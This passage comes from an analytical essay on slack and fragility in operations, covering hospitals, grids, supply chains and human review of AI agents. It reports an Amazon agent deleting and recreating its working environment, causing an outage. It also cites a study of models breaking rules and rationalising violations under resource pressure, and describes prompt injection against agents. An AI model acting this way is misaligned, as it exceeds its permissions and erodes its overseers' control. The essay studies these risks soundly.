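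The firm also has to switch suppliers before the shortage spreads. Martin and colleagues assume it can switch in every period and have not simulated slower switching. If the economy would otherwise collapse in ten periods, a contract that takes twelve to negotiate would come too late. Software that already has approved suppliers on file could place the order much faster, which is one way automation could restore slack. But the suppliers' bad periods also have to be independent, and four suppliers that use the same port may all run short together.

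The model leaves out prices, which would rise in a real shortage, discouraging some buyers and attracting new sellers. Martin and colleagues reply that a higher price can't produce a missing part overnight. That is reasonable for a shortage lasting days, but less so for one lasting months.

### A hospital with no free beds

Cook and Rasmussen describe what happens when a hospital uses up its last spare beds. They call this "going solid", nuclear power slang for a boiler filling completely with water. With no steam left in it, the boiler suddenly becomes dangerous and hard to control.

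Their main case comes from a large American hospital. A routine operation on patient A was almost over when a nurse called the recovery room and found that it had no space. The explanation involved three other patients:

- Patient B was in the recovery room because intensive care was full.
- Patient C was in intensive care, and was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward was full.
- Patient D was on the ward, ready to go home, and was waiting for a relative to collect him.

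Patient A therefore had to stay in the operating room because another patient was waiting for a lift home. One free bed in any of the three units would have solved the problem. Without one, each unit passed on the full delay, like a step with no buffer in the delay model.

The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Staff paired each new surgical patient with someone they expected to discharge, so that a bed would come free as the operation ended. Senior managers joined decisions about individual beds, and the hospital created a nursing post to coordinate them. The pairing let more operations go ahead, but it made each one depend on another patient leaving on time.

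In another case, staff had become used to starting operations before an intensive care bed was available. They had already anaesthetised a patient when someone in intensive care became too ill to be moved out, so they had to cancel the operation.

Some staff protected their own units by hiding capacity. They might claim that an empty bed was being cleaned, or keep a patient in intensive care longer than necessary to reserve the bed for someone else. This gave one unit a little slack but helped keep the whole hospital full. It would also make the reported numbers unreliable for any software that used them to allocate beds.

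Cook and Rasmussen report no injury in either case. They argue that going solid makes accidents more likely and harder to recover from, without directly causing them. The two cases show that an ordinary event can hold up an operation three units away, but measuring how much more likely accidents become would require hospital mortality records. A hospital may have little reason to leave this state, because spreading its fixed costs over more patients may leave it better off financially as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

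### Do operations settle near the critical point?

The alarming results in these models apply to operations near or beyond a critical point. A buffer is unlikely to be within a few per cent of its critical size by chance, so the argument depends on there being some other reason for operations to end up there.

The usual explanation is self-organised criticality, an idea from the physicist Per Bak and his colleagues. If someone slowly drops sand onto a table, the pile gets steeper, and each rolling grain dislodges more grains. Beyond a critical slope, each rolling grain dislodges more than one other on average, and a single grain can start a landslide that flattens the pile. The sand then builds up again, so the pile keeps returning to the critical slope without anyone aiming for it.

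Bouchaud applies this to train timetables. As long as the buffer is well above its critical size, an operator who trims it sees only small, occasional disruptions, so feels justified in trimming it again. Eventually a major breakdown occurs, regulators insist on larger buffers, and the cycle starts over. This resembles the gradual outward movement of Rasmussen's marginal boundary, except that Bouchaud adds a critical point at which the consequences change abruptly.

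He and Moran's group also compare the cycle with the work of Hyman Minsky, an American economist who studied financial crises. After a crash, regulators limit the risks that banks may take. The limits work, so the memory of the crash fades and bankers argue that the rules are unnecessary. Once regulators relax enough of them, the next crash follows.

The comparison with sand is weak in one respect, because a landslide flattens the pile by itself, while after a breakdown somebody has to decide to restore the buffer, and by how much. Even in Bouchaud's sandpile model, a pile that collapses completely after each landslide spends no more time just below the critical slope than at any gentler slope. An operator who rebuilt a large reserve after every breakdown would likewise pass the critical point occasionally but not stay near it.

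An operation is more likely to stay near the critical point if its managers get quick feedback. In Bouchaud's example, people take precautions when epidemic cases rise and drop them when cases fall, so each infected person continues to infect about one other. A railway manager who sees the previous day's delays every morning could adjust buffers similarly. Serious accidents are too rare to provide this kind of feedback.

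Bouchaud also mentions that good control can itself cause trouble. A stick balanced on a fingertip is easy to correct when it leans, because its movement shows how fast it is falling. When it is almost upright, it moves too little to judge by, so the next correction may be badly wrong. Software that smooths out every small delay could similarly leave its operators short of information, although Bouchaud's examples are heartbeats, brain activity and financial markets, not scheduled operations.

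None of these arguments includes a calculation of how much buffer an operator would choose to hold. In the delay model, the researchers set the buffer themselves. Moran and colleagues expect operators to end up near the critical point because buffers cost money. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they argue for this step without modelling the cost of stock. Bouchaud makes a similar criticism of the supply-chain model that Bak and three co-authors published in 1993. They chose its production rules to make it critical, and it remains unclear how real supply chains would become critical.

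Cost pressure explains why an operator cuts a buffer, but the operator also pays for at least some of the resulting delays. The queue formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a repair shop receives ten jobs an hour at random and can buy as much capacity as it likes. Delaying one job by an hour does damage equal to the cost of capacity for one more job in that hour. The shop chooses the capacity that minimises its own total cost.

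| Share of the damage that the shop pays for | Capacity it chooses, jobs per hour | Utilisation | Average time per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.2 | 76% | 19 minutes |
| One-tenth | 11.0 | 91% | 1 hour |
| One-hundredth | 10.3 | 97% | 3 hours 10 minutes |

A shop that pays for all the damage stays well away from its limit, however carefully it optimises. A shop moves close to its limit only when customers or other people bear nearly all the harm. More exact software could make a shop that pays for all the damage safer, if its manager had been underestimating the cost of delay.

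Elliott and colleagues come closest to showing how cost pressure can lead firms to leave a network at its threshold. Firms in their model pay for reliability, but this can still happen, though only when productivity is intermediate. In more productive networks, firms invest enough to stay clear of the threshold, and in the least productive ones they can't sustain any investment. If one product is fragile, every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly, becomes fragile too. The firms invest in more reliable suppliers, not larger stocks or longer buffers, so the result may not hold for those forms of slack.

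Evidence that real operations sit near a critical point is still missing. A record of many small disruptions and a few enormous ones would fit the theory but could have other causes. Bouchaud notes that a few very large firms can cause big swings in a whole economy through their size alone. In his later review, he adds that an economy can also fluctuate chaotically far from any critical point, although those fluctuations need not follow a power law.

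The best support Martin and colleagues cite is a study of French firms during the Covid-19 supply disruptions. Firms with low stocks or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output. This finding is a good reason to hold stock, but it would be just as true in an economy nowhere near a critical point.

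## Staff, skills and human review as slack

The models of queues, delays and shortages omit most of what people do when something goes wrong. A spare motor can only replace another motor, but a spare sorting worker can read labels by eye, load a van or phone a customer, and can decide which of these is needed that night. This makes staff the most adaptable slack an operation has, but also the hardest to value, because nobody can list in advance everything they might have to do.

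Automation can remove the staff who provide slack. It can also keep them but take away the practice they need to step in, or the time they need to check what the software has done.

### Taking over when automation fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who then watch the system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a few years may be a beginner again. Operators mostly have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than ordinary manual work did.

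Operators who take over when automation fails also have to find out what is going on. Someone who controls a process by hand has a rough idea of what it has just done and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. A sudden failure leaves no time for this. People can't stay ready by watching more closely either, because experiments had shown that attention to a display fades within about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

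Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, regular practice on a simulator. Both take up paid hours without adding output on a normal day. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A manager under cost pressure is likely to see reliability as a reason to cut training instead. If a depot's scanner fails once in three years, dropping the monthly drill in reading labels by eye looks like an obvious saving.

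Fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and manual procedures that can take over when automation fails, may also last for a while after the change and then disappear. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have. A depot could pass every test of its fallback for ten years, then fail one after its older sorters retire.

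### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known recent evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. After the centres introduced it, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor could use it, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

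| Period | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive when they work without it.

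Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness could explain some of the fall. The last row of the table slightly supports this, because the doctors found fewer adenomas even with the software than they had before it arrived, although that gap could be chance. There were no comparison centres without the software, so lost skill, heavier workloads and a change in the patients are all possible explanations. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They seem more likely to have developed a habit of waiting for the software to point something out, which may be quicker to reverse.

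Pilots are a useful comparison because they have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even though they rarely practised it. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. These tasks depend on the running picture that Bainbridge worried about, which practising hand-flying alone would not restore.

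People who have never done the work by hand may never acquire the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and chose at random which of them had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz afterwards they averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than people who handed it the task. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the colonoscopy comparison, but the study covered only one short session, and a supervisor of coding agents would need the skill for years.

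### Why a failed task can cost more than it saved

When a task stops and nobody can take it over, the loss depends on whether the operation's other work can make up for it. Usually it can't. For example, extra vans don't help a depot that can't read its labels. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this idea to model an economy in which every task is essential and the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output.

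Suppose that a task accounts for a share s of total cost, and that productivity in that task alone changes by a factor m. In the model, before anyone adapts,

new output / old output = (1 − s + s × m^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, the tasks combine in fixed proportions. The table shows how total output changes when a task that accounts for 1 per cent of cost becomes ten times as productive or a tenth as productive.

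| Elasticity, σ | Tenfold improvement | Tenfold failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.3% | −68% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% |
| 0.9 | +2.1% | −3% |

The improvement helps little because the other 99 per cent of the work is no faster. Even infinite productivity in the task would add only about 0.4 per cent to output at an elasticity of 0.3. At the same elasticity, Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive automation of all cognitive work, which they value at a third of the economy, would raise output by slightly less than a fifth. A failure in the task, by contrast, limits what all the other work can produce.

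Neely's commentary *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (2026) attributes a 68 per cent fall to the model. That figure requires an elasticity of 0.2, whereas Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 as their baseline in March 2026, which gives 39 per cent. The direction is the same for any elasticity below 1, but the size of the asymmetry depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for a depot or a hospital. Jones and Tonetti infer theirs from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They cite estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7 and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog whose author expects much faster growth than Jones does, disputes how far such bottlenecks will hold the economy back. An operation has few ways to rearrange its work within a single night, so its elasticity may well be lower than one estimated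 over years.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that people never take back a task once machines have taken it over, which they consider plausible because they study periods of a decade or longer. In an outage lasting hours, however, the loss depends heavily on whether people can take the task back. If the software fails as in the second row of the table, but staff can step in at half the usual rate, output falls by 1.7 per cent instead of 39. Even fairly poor fallback capacity prevents most of the loss if it is available at once, so a drill that leaves people slow but able to do the job may be worth far more than its cost suggests.

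Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI because many tasks have to improve together, but that they may bring the dangers sooner because an attacker needs to damage only one link.

### Review time and fast drafts

Checking is another task that other work can't replace. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, quotes a paper's prediction that the scarce resource in an economy of AI agents will be people's capacity to verify results. If that is right, cost pressure will fall heavily on review, because review will be the remaining expense.

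An hour of review is slack in the same way as the depot's spare hour. The reviewer usually finds nothing serious, and the output would have been the same without the check. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), a secondhand account of a Reuters investigation, reports that changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms rose by 220 per cent as agents took on more of the work. If its total review hours stayed the same, a team that used to spend ten minutes on each change would have just over three. It could keep the ten minutes by letting changes queue or adding reviewers. Meta's executives had modelled scenarios in which some teams shrank by as much as 60 per cent, although the company cancelled the second of two rounds of job cuts in May 2026.

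A company can also save review time by letting software carry out several steps in a row and having a person check only the end result. This removes the intermediate checks that served as buffers, so an error in the first step reaches the last before anyone looks.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models four ways this kind of saving might affect safety engineers, who try to list everything that could go wrong with a machine before it goes into use. First, managers see an AI system draft the list in minutes and allow the engineers less time. The other three effects come from the draft itself. Engineers think mainly of hazards that fit its categories, spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for gaps, and lose confidence in any hazard it leaves out. In Siddique's example of a care robot for elderly people, a draft based on general robotics might cover collisions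 and mechanical failure but miss how a person with dementia would react to the machine.

In the model, each effect reduces the ability left by the previous ones, so the losses compound. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70 per cent of the hazards, the AI finds 50 per cent, and the two miss hazards independently. Suppose also that each effect leaves the engineer with four-fifths of the ability they had before it.

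| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone, with full time | 70% |
| Engineer reviews the AI's draft, with all four effects | 64% |
| Engineer and AI work separately and then combine their lists, with less time | 78% |

The AI is equally good in the last two rows. When the engineer works without seeing the draft, three of the effects disappear and only the shortage of time remains. Only this separation would let managers cut the engineer's time by up to 43 per cent without making the combined list worse than the engineer's own, assuming ability fell in proportion to time.

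Siddique's conclusions that the effects multiply and that separate work has an advantage follow from how he defines the effects, so they hold if his description of the engineers is right. He doesn't measure the effects. His figure for attention, that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort verifying the draft, is his own estimate, and he gives no data on how often managers shorten an analysis after seeing an AI draft. He reports that some vendors and consultants promise cuts of 60 to 80 per cent in certification effort, which shows that managers are at least hearing the argument. He also cites a study of 758 consultants that gives some experimental support for the general danger, since AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

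### How approval loosens with experience

Reviewers may also stop checking without a manager telling them to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on this from its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent.

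Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work between one user message and the next. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which would be a change in the kind of supervision rather than a loss of it.

The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it. When the agent no longer stops for approval, more happens in each turn, so interruptions could rise per turn and still fall per action. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. An interruption may also come too late. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and Bainbridge thought people were bad at watching for that long.

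Requiring an AI agent to ask permission every time does not guarantee careful review. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading them, but someone who has approved hundreds in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Anthropic responded with software that screens actions in place of the user. It missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. A tired reviewer might miss more than that, though a careful one would hope to do better.

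In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to the companies that sell AI agents and the organisations that use them. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can also hide commands in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Yet more and more systems let a model's output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing bad happens, so people grow more trusting, relax the controls or stop overseeing the agent, and treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security. The programmer Willison (2025) shares the concern and wonders whether anyone will care before prompt injection causes serious economic harm.

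Some of the loosening of supervision that worries Rehberger may be justified. A user who has watched an agent for months has learned something about how it behaves, much as an airline learns how its parts wear. During the second half of 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that some of the earlier supervision had become unnecessary.

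His argument is stronger when harm would be rare or deliberate. After 750 sessions without harm, the true rate of harmful sessions could still be as high as 1 in 250, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That limit assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, which an attacker will try to prevent. NASA had damaged seals to examine after some of its flights, but a user who has never been attacked has no such warning sign. Long experience with an agent is therefore a reasonable guide to its ordinary mistakes but a poor guide to its security.

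### Amazon's outages and its review rules

Amazon had set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI coding tools at least once a week. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of these tools, an agent called Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Employees told the newspaper about a second incident involving another of Amazon's AI tools.

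Amazon replied that the cause was user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their cloud spending, in one region of mainland China. Amazon also said that the second incident had not affected any customer-facing cloud service. Even so, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

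Larger failures followed in Amazon's shops. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported that customers saw wrong delivery times on 2 March 2026, that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders as a result, and that an internal review named Amazon's assistant Q as one of the main contributors. Three days later, a faulty change released without the usual documentation and approval disrupted the site for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for engineers listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a series of incidents.

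Amazon also disputed this account, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Some engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle, which Amazon also rejected.

The role of slack is fairly clear despite the dispute about AI, because in both accounts one person's mistake could get a long way before anyone else had to look at it. Amazon responded by restoring review by a second person. According to Business Insider, it began a 90-day period in which two people had to review changes to about 335 critical systems, and a senior executive described the aim as "controlled friction". The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's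 approval for AI-assisted changes.

Cook and Rasmussen expected an organisation to respond this way to a painful accident, moving the marginal boundary back in one step. It is harder to know whether the boundary will stay there, because the two-person rule was temporary and Amazon planned to replace it with more lasting safeguards, some of them AI agents.

Amazon's experience may be common. In a survey reported in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), four in five organisations said AI code had caused them outages. But most organisations of any size have also had outages from code written by people. To show that AI makes outages worse, a survey would need to compare the number and length of outages per change before and after organisations started using AI code.

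### Whether agents drift themselves

So far the people around the software have done the drifting. An agent may also skip a safety check if that is the best way to finish the task. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, argue that a shortage of time or resources can have this effect without anyone trying to mislead the agent. They define pressure roughly as

(work still required / resources left) × urgency

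and suppose that the agent chooses the action with the lowest total of

pressure × chance of failing + penalty for breaking a rule

The second term applies only to actions that break a rule. For example, an agent at the depot that has to rebook late parcels might have a 60 per cent chance of failing if it obeys a weight limit and a 10 per cent chance if it ignores the limit. If the penalty is 1, obeying is better at a pressure of 1, with a total of 0.6 against 1.1, but breaking the rule is better at a pressure of 3, with a total of 1.3 against 1.8. The switch comes at a pressure of 2. Jiang and colleagues say that it happens once pressure exceeds the penalty, but that is exact only if obeying is certain to fail and breaking the rule is certain to succeed.

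Spare resources keep the pressure down. If a job takes 40 steps and the agent may use 50, its pressure starts at 0.8, leaving urgency aside. Fifteen failed attempts to reach a shipper's website would leave 35 steps and raise the pressure to 40/35, or 1.14. With an allowance of 80 steps, the same failures would raise the pressure only from 0.50 to 0.62. An owner who trims the allowance to save on computing is cutting slack, like a manager who shortens a shift.

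Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that pressure grows without limit as any agent nears the end of its resources, even if nothing goes wrong, but their formula does not support this. In a trouble-free run with an allowance of 50 steps, the agent has 5 steps of work and 15 steps of allowance left after step 35, so its pressure has fallen to 0.33. Pressure grows without limit only when setbacks have used up the spare steps. The researchers describe the equations as conceptual rather than meant for calculation, so the equations offer at most a plausible mechanism.

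To test the idea, the researchers adapted three standard sets of tasks for agents and added a medical scenario. Each combined a strict rule with a goal that the agent could reach only, or most efficiently, by breaking the rule. For example, an agent might urgently need to arrive somewhere but be forbidden to fly. If the agent could not reach the goal within the rules, the right response was to refuse and explain why. Under high pressure, the share of rules that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed fell from 71 to 55 per cent, while its success rate rose from 61 to 69 per cent, which suggests that breaking rules helped it reach its goals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop in rule-following, of 22 percentage points.

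These results show that some models break rules when a rule blocks the goal. They are weaker evidence that dwindling resources are the reason, because the tasks put the rule in conflict with the goal, and GPT-4o was already breaking nearly three rules in ten under low pressure. Jiang and colleagues also want to distinguish their kind of pressure from urgent wording, but the example about flying puts the urgency in the request. A cleaner test would keep the task and wording the same and vary only the number of spare steps. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

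Jiang and colleagues also claim that more capable models are better at rationalising violations. On a five-point scale of how elaborately a model justified itself, GPT-4o scored 4.6 and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 1.6. When the researchers had GPT-4o criticise its own plan before acting, its score rose slightly, to 4.8. This would be a concern for companies that use one agent to review another, but GPT-4o also assigned the scores, and a comparison of two models can't show a general trend.

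Even on their account, the agent gives in to pressure within a single task and starts the next one with fresh resources. The drift that Rasmussen and Dekker describe carries over from one day to the next, so an agent can drift in their sense only if something preserves the lapse. Its stored notes might preserve it, if they record a shortcut as the way to do the job. Developers could also preserve it if they trained a new version on runs that met their deadlines and didn't check how those runs had met them. The delivery platforms' software may have learned from the riders' traffic violations in much the same way.

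## What records of real breakdowns show

Most of the argument so far rests on models, short experiments and single cases. Hospitals, power grids and supply chains have left larger bodies of records, and several recent breakdowns have official or company explanations. Four questions apply to each of them:

1. Was the trigger small?
2. Was slack thin beforehand?
3. Did thin slack determine how much harm followed?
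4. Had optimising software thinned it?

Comparisons between operations with little slack and operations with ample slack that faced the same problem are scarce, as Perrow complained, but there is one each for hospital patients, French importers and American airlines.

### Full hospitals and mortality

Cook and Rasmussen suspected that hospitals are more dangerous when they are full, but nobody came to harm in their cases. In *Stress on the Ward* (2015), Ludwig Kuntz, Roman Mennicken and Stefan Scholtes looked for this danger in the discharge records of 82,280 patients at 83 German hospitals. All the patients had one of six conditions that carry a high risk of death. The researchers calculated how full each patient's department had been during the first seven days after admission, then looked for an occupancy level above which more patients died within those seven days.

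Kuntz and colleagues put the tipping point at 92.5 per cent department occupancy. About 17 per cent of the patients, some 14,000 people, experienced higher occupancy in their first week. The researchers attribute one in seven of the deaths in this group to crowding.

Their explanation resembles the delay model's critical buffer. On a busy day managers can call in staff or move patients elsewhere, and these measures absorb the extra work until they run out. After that, doctors and nurses have to ration their attention, and stress makes mistakes more likely.

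A department's average occupancy can look safe even if it often crosses such a threshold. Suppose a department with 40 beds has 34 patients on average, or 85 per cent occupancy, and the number follows a Poisson distribution. It will be more than 92.5 per cent full on about 27 per cent of days. If ten such departments shared their 400 beds, they would be that full on only 5 per cent of days. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that pooling the capacity of nearby hospitals would have prevented 34 per cent of the deaths due to high occupancy. Pooling would help less if an epidemic filled all the hospitals at once.

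Other research provides stronger evidence for the danger than for the threshold. Flemming Madsen and colleagues (2014) examined 2.65 million admissions to Danish medical departments and found death rates 9 per cent higher at high occupancy than at low. *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (2011), by Jack Needleman and colleagues, followed nearly 198,000 admissions to one American hospital. A patient's risk of death rose by about 2 per cent for each shift on which the unit was at least eight nursing hours short of its target. If the effect compounds, ten such shifts raise the risk by about 22 per cent. Needleman's method adds up short-staffed shifts, so it can detect harm that builds steadily but not harm that begins suddenly.

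Laia Bosque-Mercader and Luigi Siciliani (2023) give a stronger reason for doubt. English hospitals with higher occupancy between 2010 and 2018 also had higher mortality, but they did not find that the same hospital became more dangerous as it filled up. Hospitals that are always full may also be short of money or experienced staff, and those shortages, rather than high occupancy, could be harming patients. But long-run averages can hide the few very full days that Kuntz and colleagues were looking for.

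A threshold is also hard to tell from a steep curve. Waiting time in a queue rises smoothly, but so steeply near full capacity that a statistician looking for a kink may well find one. The difference matters less to a hospital manager than it might seem, because raising occupancy from 90 to 95 per cent would be a bad idea either way.

In these records the trigger was small, since a few extra admissions can fill a department, and there was little slack by definition. Crowding seems to have made ordinary illness deadlier for thousands of individual people without any hospital losing control of its work, so the harm was unlike the large accident in the original claim.

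None of these researchers compared hospitals before and after they adopted scheduling software. HCA could provide such a comparison, because only some of its locations reportedly have the Timpani system. If Timpani reduces staffing, as some nurses allege, short-staffed shifts should have become more common at those locations than at the others.

### Blackouts and the critical load

Power grids are the best place to check whether an operation settles near a critical point, because researchers have both a detailed model and decades of blackout records. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues describe the model in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007). Each simulated day goes roughly as follows:

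1. Demand is slightly higher than before, because it grows over the years, and it also fluctuates at random.
2. A program chooses the cheapest output for every power station that keeps each line within its limit. It cuts off customers only as a last resort.
3. A line may fail by chance. Its power then flows through other lines, and any line that reaches its limit may fail too. The program recalculates and the process repeats until no more lines fail.
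4. If there was a blackout, engineers increase the capacity of the lines that overloaded.

In the simulated grid, blackouts and upgrades are rare while the lines have plenty of spare capacity, so demand slowly uses that capacity up. Once little is left, frequent blackouts lead to frequent upgrades. The grid settles near a critical load, above which the risk of a large blackout rises sharply. Near that load, blackout sizes approximately follow a power law.

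Blackouts never stop for good in the model grid, because a line is upgraded only after it overloads during one. If demand grows by 2 per cent a year and each upgrade adds 5 per cent to a line's capacity, every line needs an upgrade about every two and a half years. Real engineers also build lines in response to forecasts, which could keep a grid well away from its critical load. How closely a real grid behaves like the model therefore depends on how much of its investment follows failures.

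Carreras, Dobson and colleagues also used the model to test ways of preventing blackouts. Some measures that reduced the number of small blackouts made large ones more common, because the grid then carried more load with fewer warnings. The nuclear records show the same split between frequency and size.

The sizes of real blackouts are heavy-tailed, as the model predicts. Carreras and colleagues (2004) found that the sizes of 427 North American blackouts between 1984 and 1998 roughly followed a power law. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar (2009), using records up to 2006, found that large blackouts had not become rarer and were more frequent at peak hours, when lines have the least spare capacity. Aaron Clauset and colleagues (2009) estimated the exponent α at about 1.3 for the number of customers who lose power, so a blackout ten times as large is about 20 times rarer.

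In *Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids* (2020), Tommaso Nesti, Fiona Sloothaak and Bert Zwart give a simpler explanation, attributing the heavy tail in blackout sizes to the heavy tail in city sizes. In their model, failing lines split the grid into islands, and an island that contains a very large city may not have enough power stations to supply it. The largest blackouts are therefore large because of the size of the city affected. Heavier loading can make such blackouts more frequent, but the distribution of city sizes determines the exponent, and the grid need not be near a critical point.

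Clauset and colleagues' estimate for the populations of American cities is about 1.4, close to the figure for blackouts. But the blackout estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the match is less impressive than it looks. City sizes also can't directly explain how many lines fail. Dobson (2012) studied the records of the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the American north-west, and found that most cascades stopped almost at once while a few spread to many more lines. Storms may explain part of this pattern, because a storm can bring down many lines in a day without any of them overloading the others.

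So a heavy tail in the records is weak evidence that cost pressure holds grids at a critical load. The peak-hour pattern is better evidence that thin margins matter, but it concerns how often blackouts happen and would appear in either model.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how a small event can spread. According to the joint US–Canada task force's final report (2004), a high-voltage line in northern Ohio sagged into an overgrown tree while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Over the next 36 minutes, two more lines touched trees while carrying 88 and 93 per cent of their rated loads. Staff at the local utility, FirstEnergy, did not realise what was happening because their alarm software had stopped working almost an hour before the first line failed. The blackout affected about 50 million people.

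The task force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about a fortieth of the roughly 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. The first line to fail still had more than half its capacity free. The slack was missing in the clearance between the lines and the trees, and in the operators' ability to see a problem in time to act. Skipping tree trimming, like skipping the greasing of a jackscrew, does no visible harm for years.

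Optimising software did not reduce that slack. Grid operators use programs like the one in the model, but they normally require the plan to survive the loss of any single line or power station. The software can still use up any slack beyond that requirement, and blackout records don't show how often it has.

### French importers and their stocks

China's lockdown in early 2020 was a very large disturbance, and the French firms it hit held different amounts of stock. In *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (2022), Raphaël Lafrogne-Joussier, Julien Martin and Isabelle Mejean compared firms that had been importing from China just before the lockdown with similar firms that had not. Between February and June 2020, domestic sales at the exposed firms fell by about 5.5 per cent relative to the others, and exports fell by about 5 per cent.

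Exposed firms with relatively large inventories coped better. Firms did not hold stock at random, so good management could explain part of the difference, but the result is consistent with inventory acting as a buffer.

Buying inputs from several countries did not seem to help. Martin and colleagues make alternative suppliers sound more useful than this when they cite the study for their model of shortages. The finding does fit their model, though, in which a firm has to switch suppliers before its stock runs out. A second supplier is of little use if it can't raise its output by then.

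A loss of about 5 per cent after such a large shock is also far smaller than the collapse the model allows. The Japanese earthquake of 2011 had a similar result. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues, in *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), found that the damage spread to the suppliers and customers of firms in the disaster area, then to firms further along the chain, and reduced Japan's economic growth by about 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Shortages do spread between firms, but in these two cases most of the economy kept working. Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues compared how much stock the French firms held, not how they had decided on it, so it is unknown whether inventory software had reduced those stocks.

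### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A severe winter storm disrupted most American airlines just before Christmas 2022, and most recovered within a few days. Southwest Airlines kept cancelling flights until 29 December. According to the US Department of Transportation, it cancelled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. The department later imposed a $140 million penalty on the airline.

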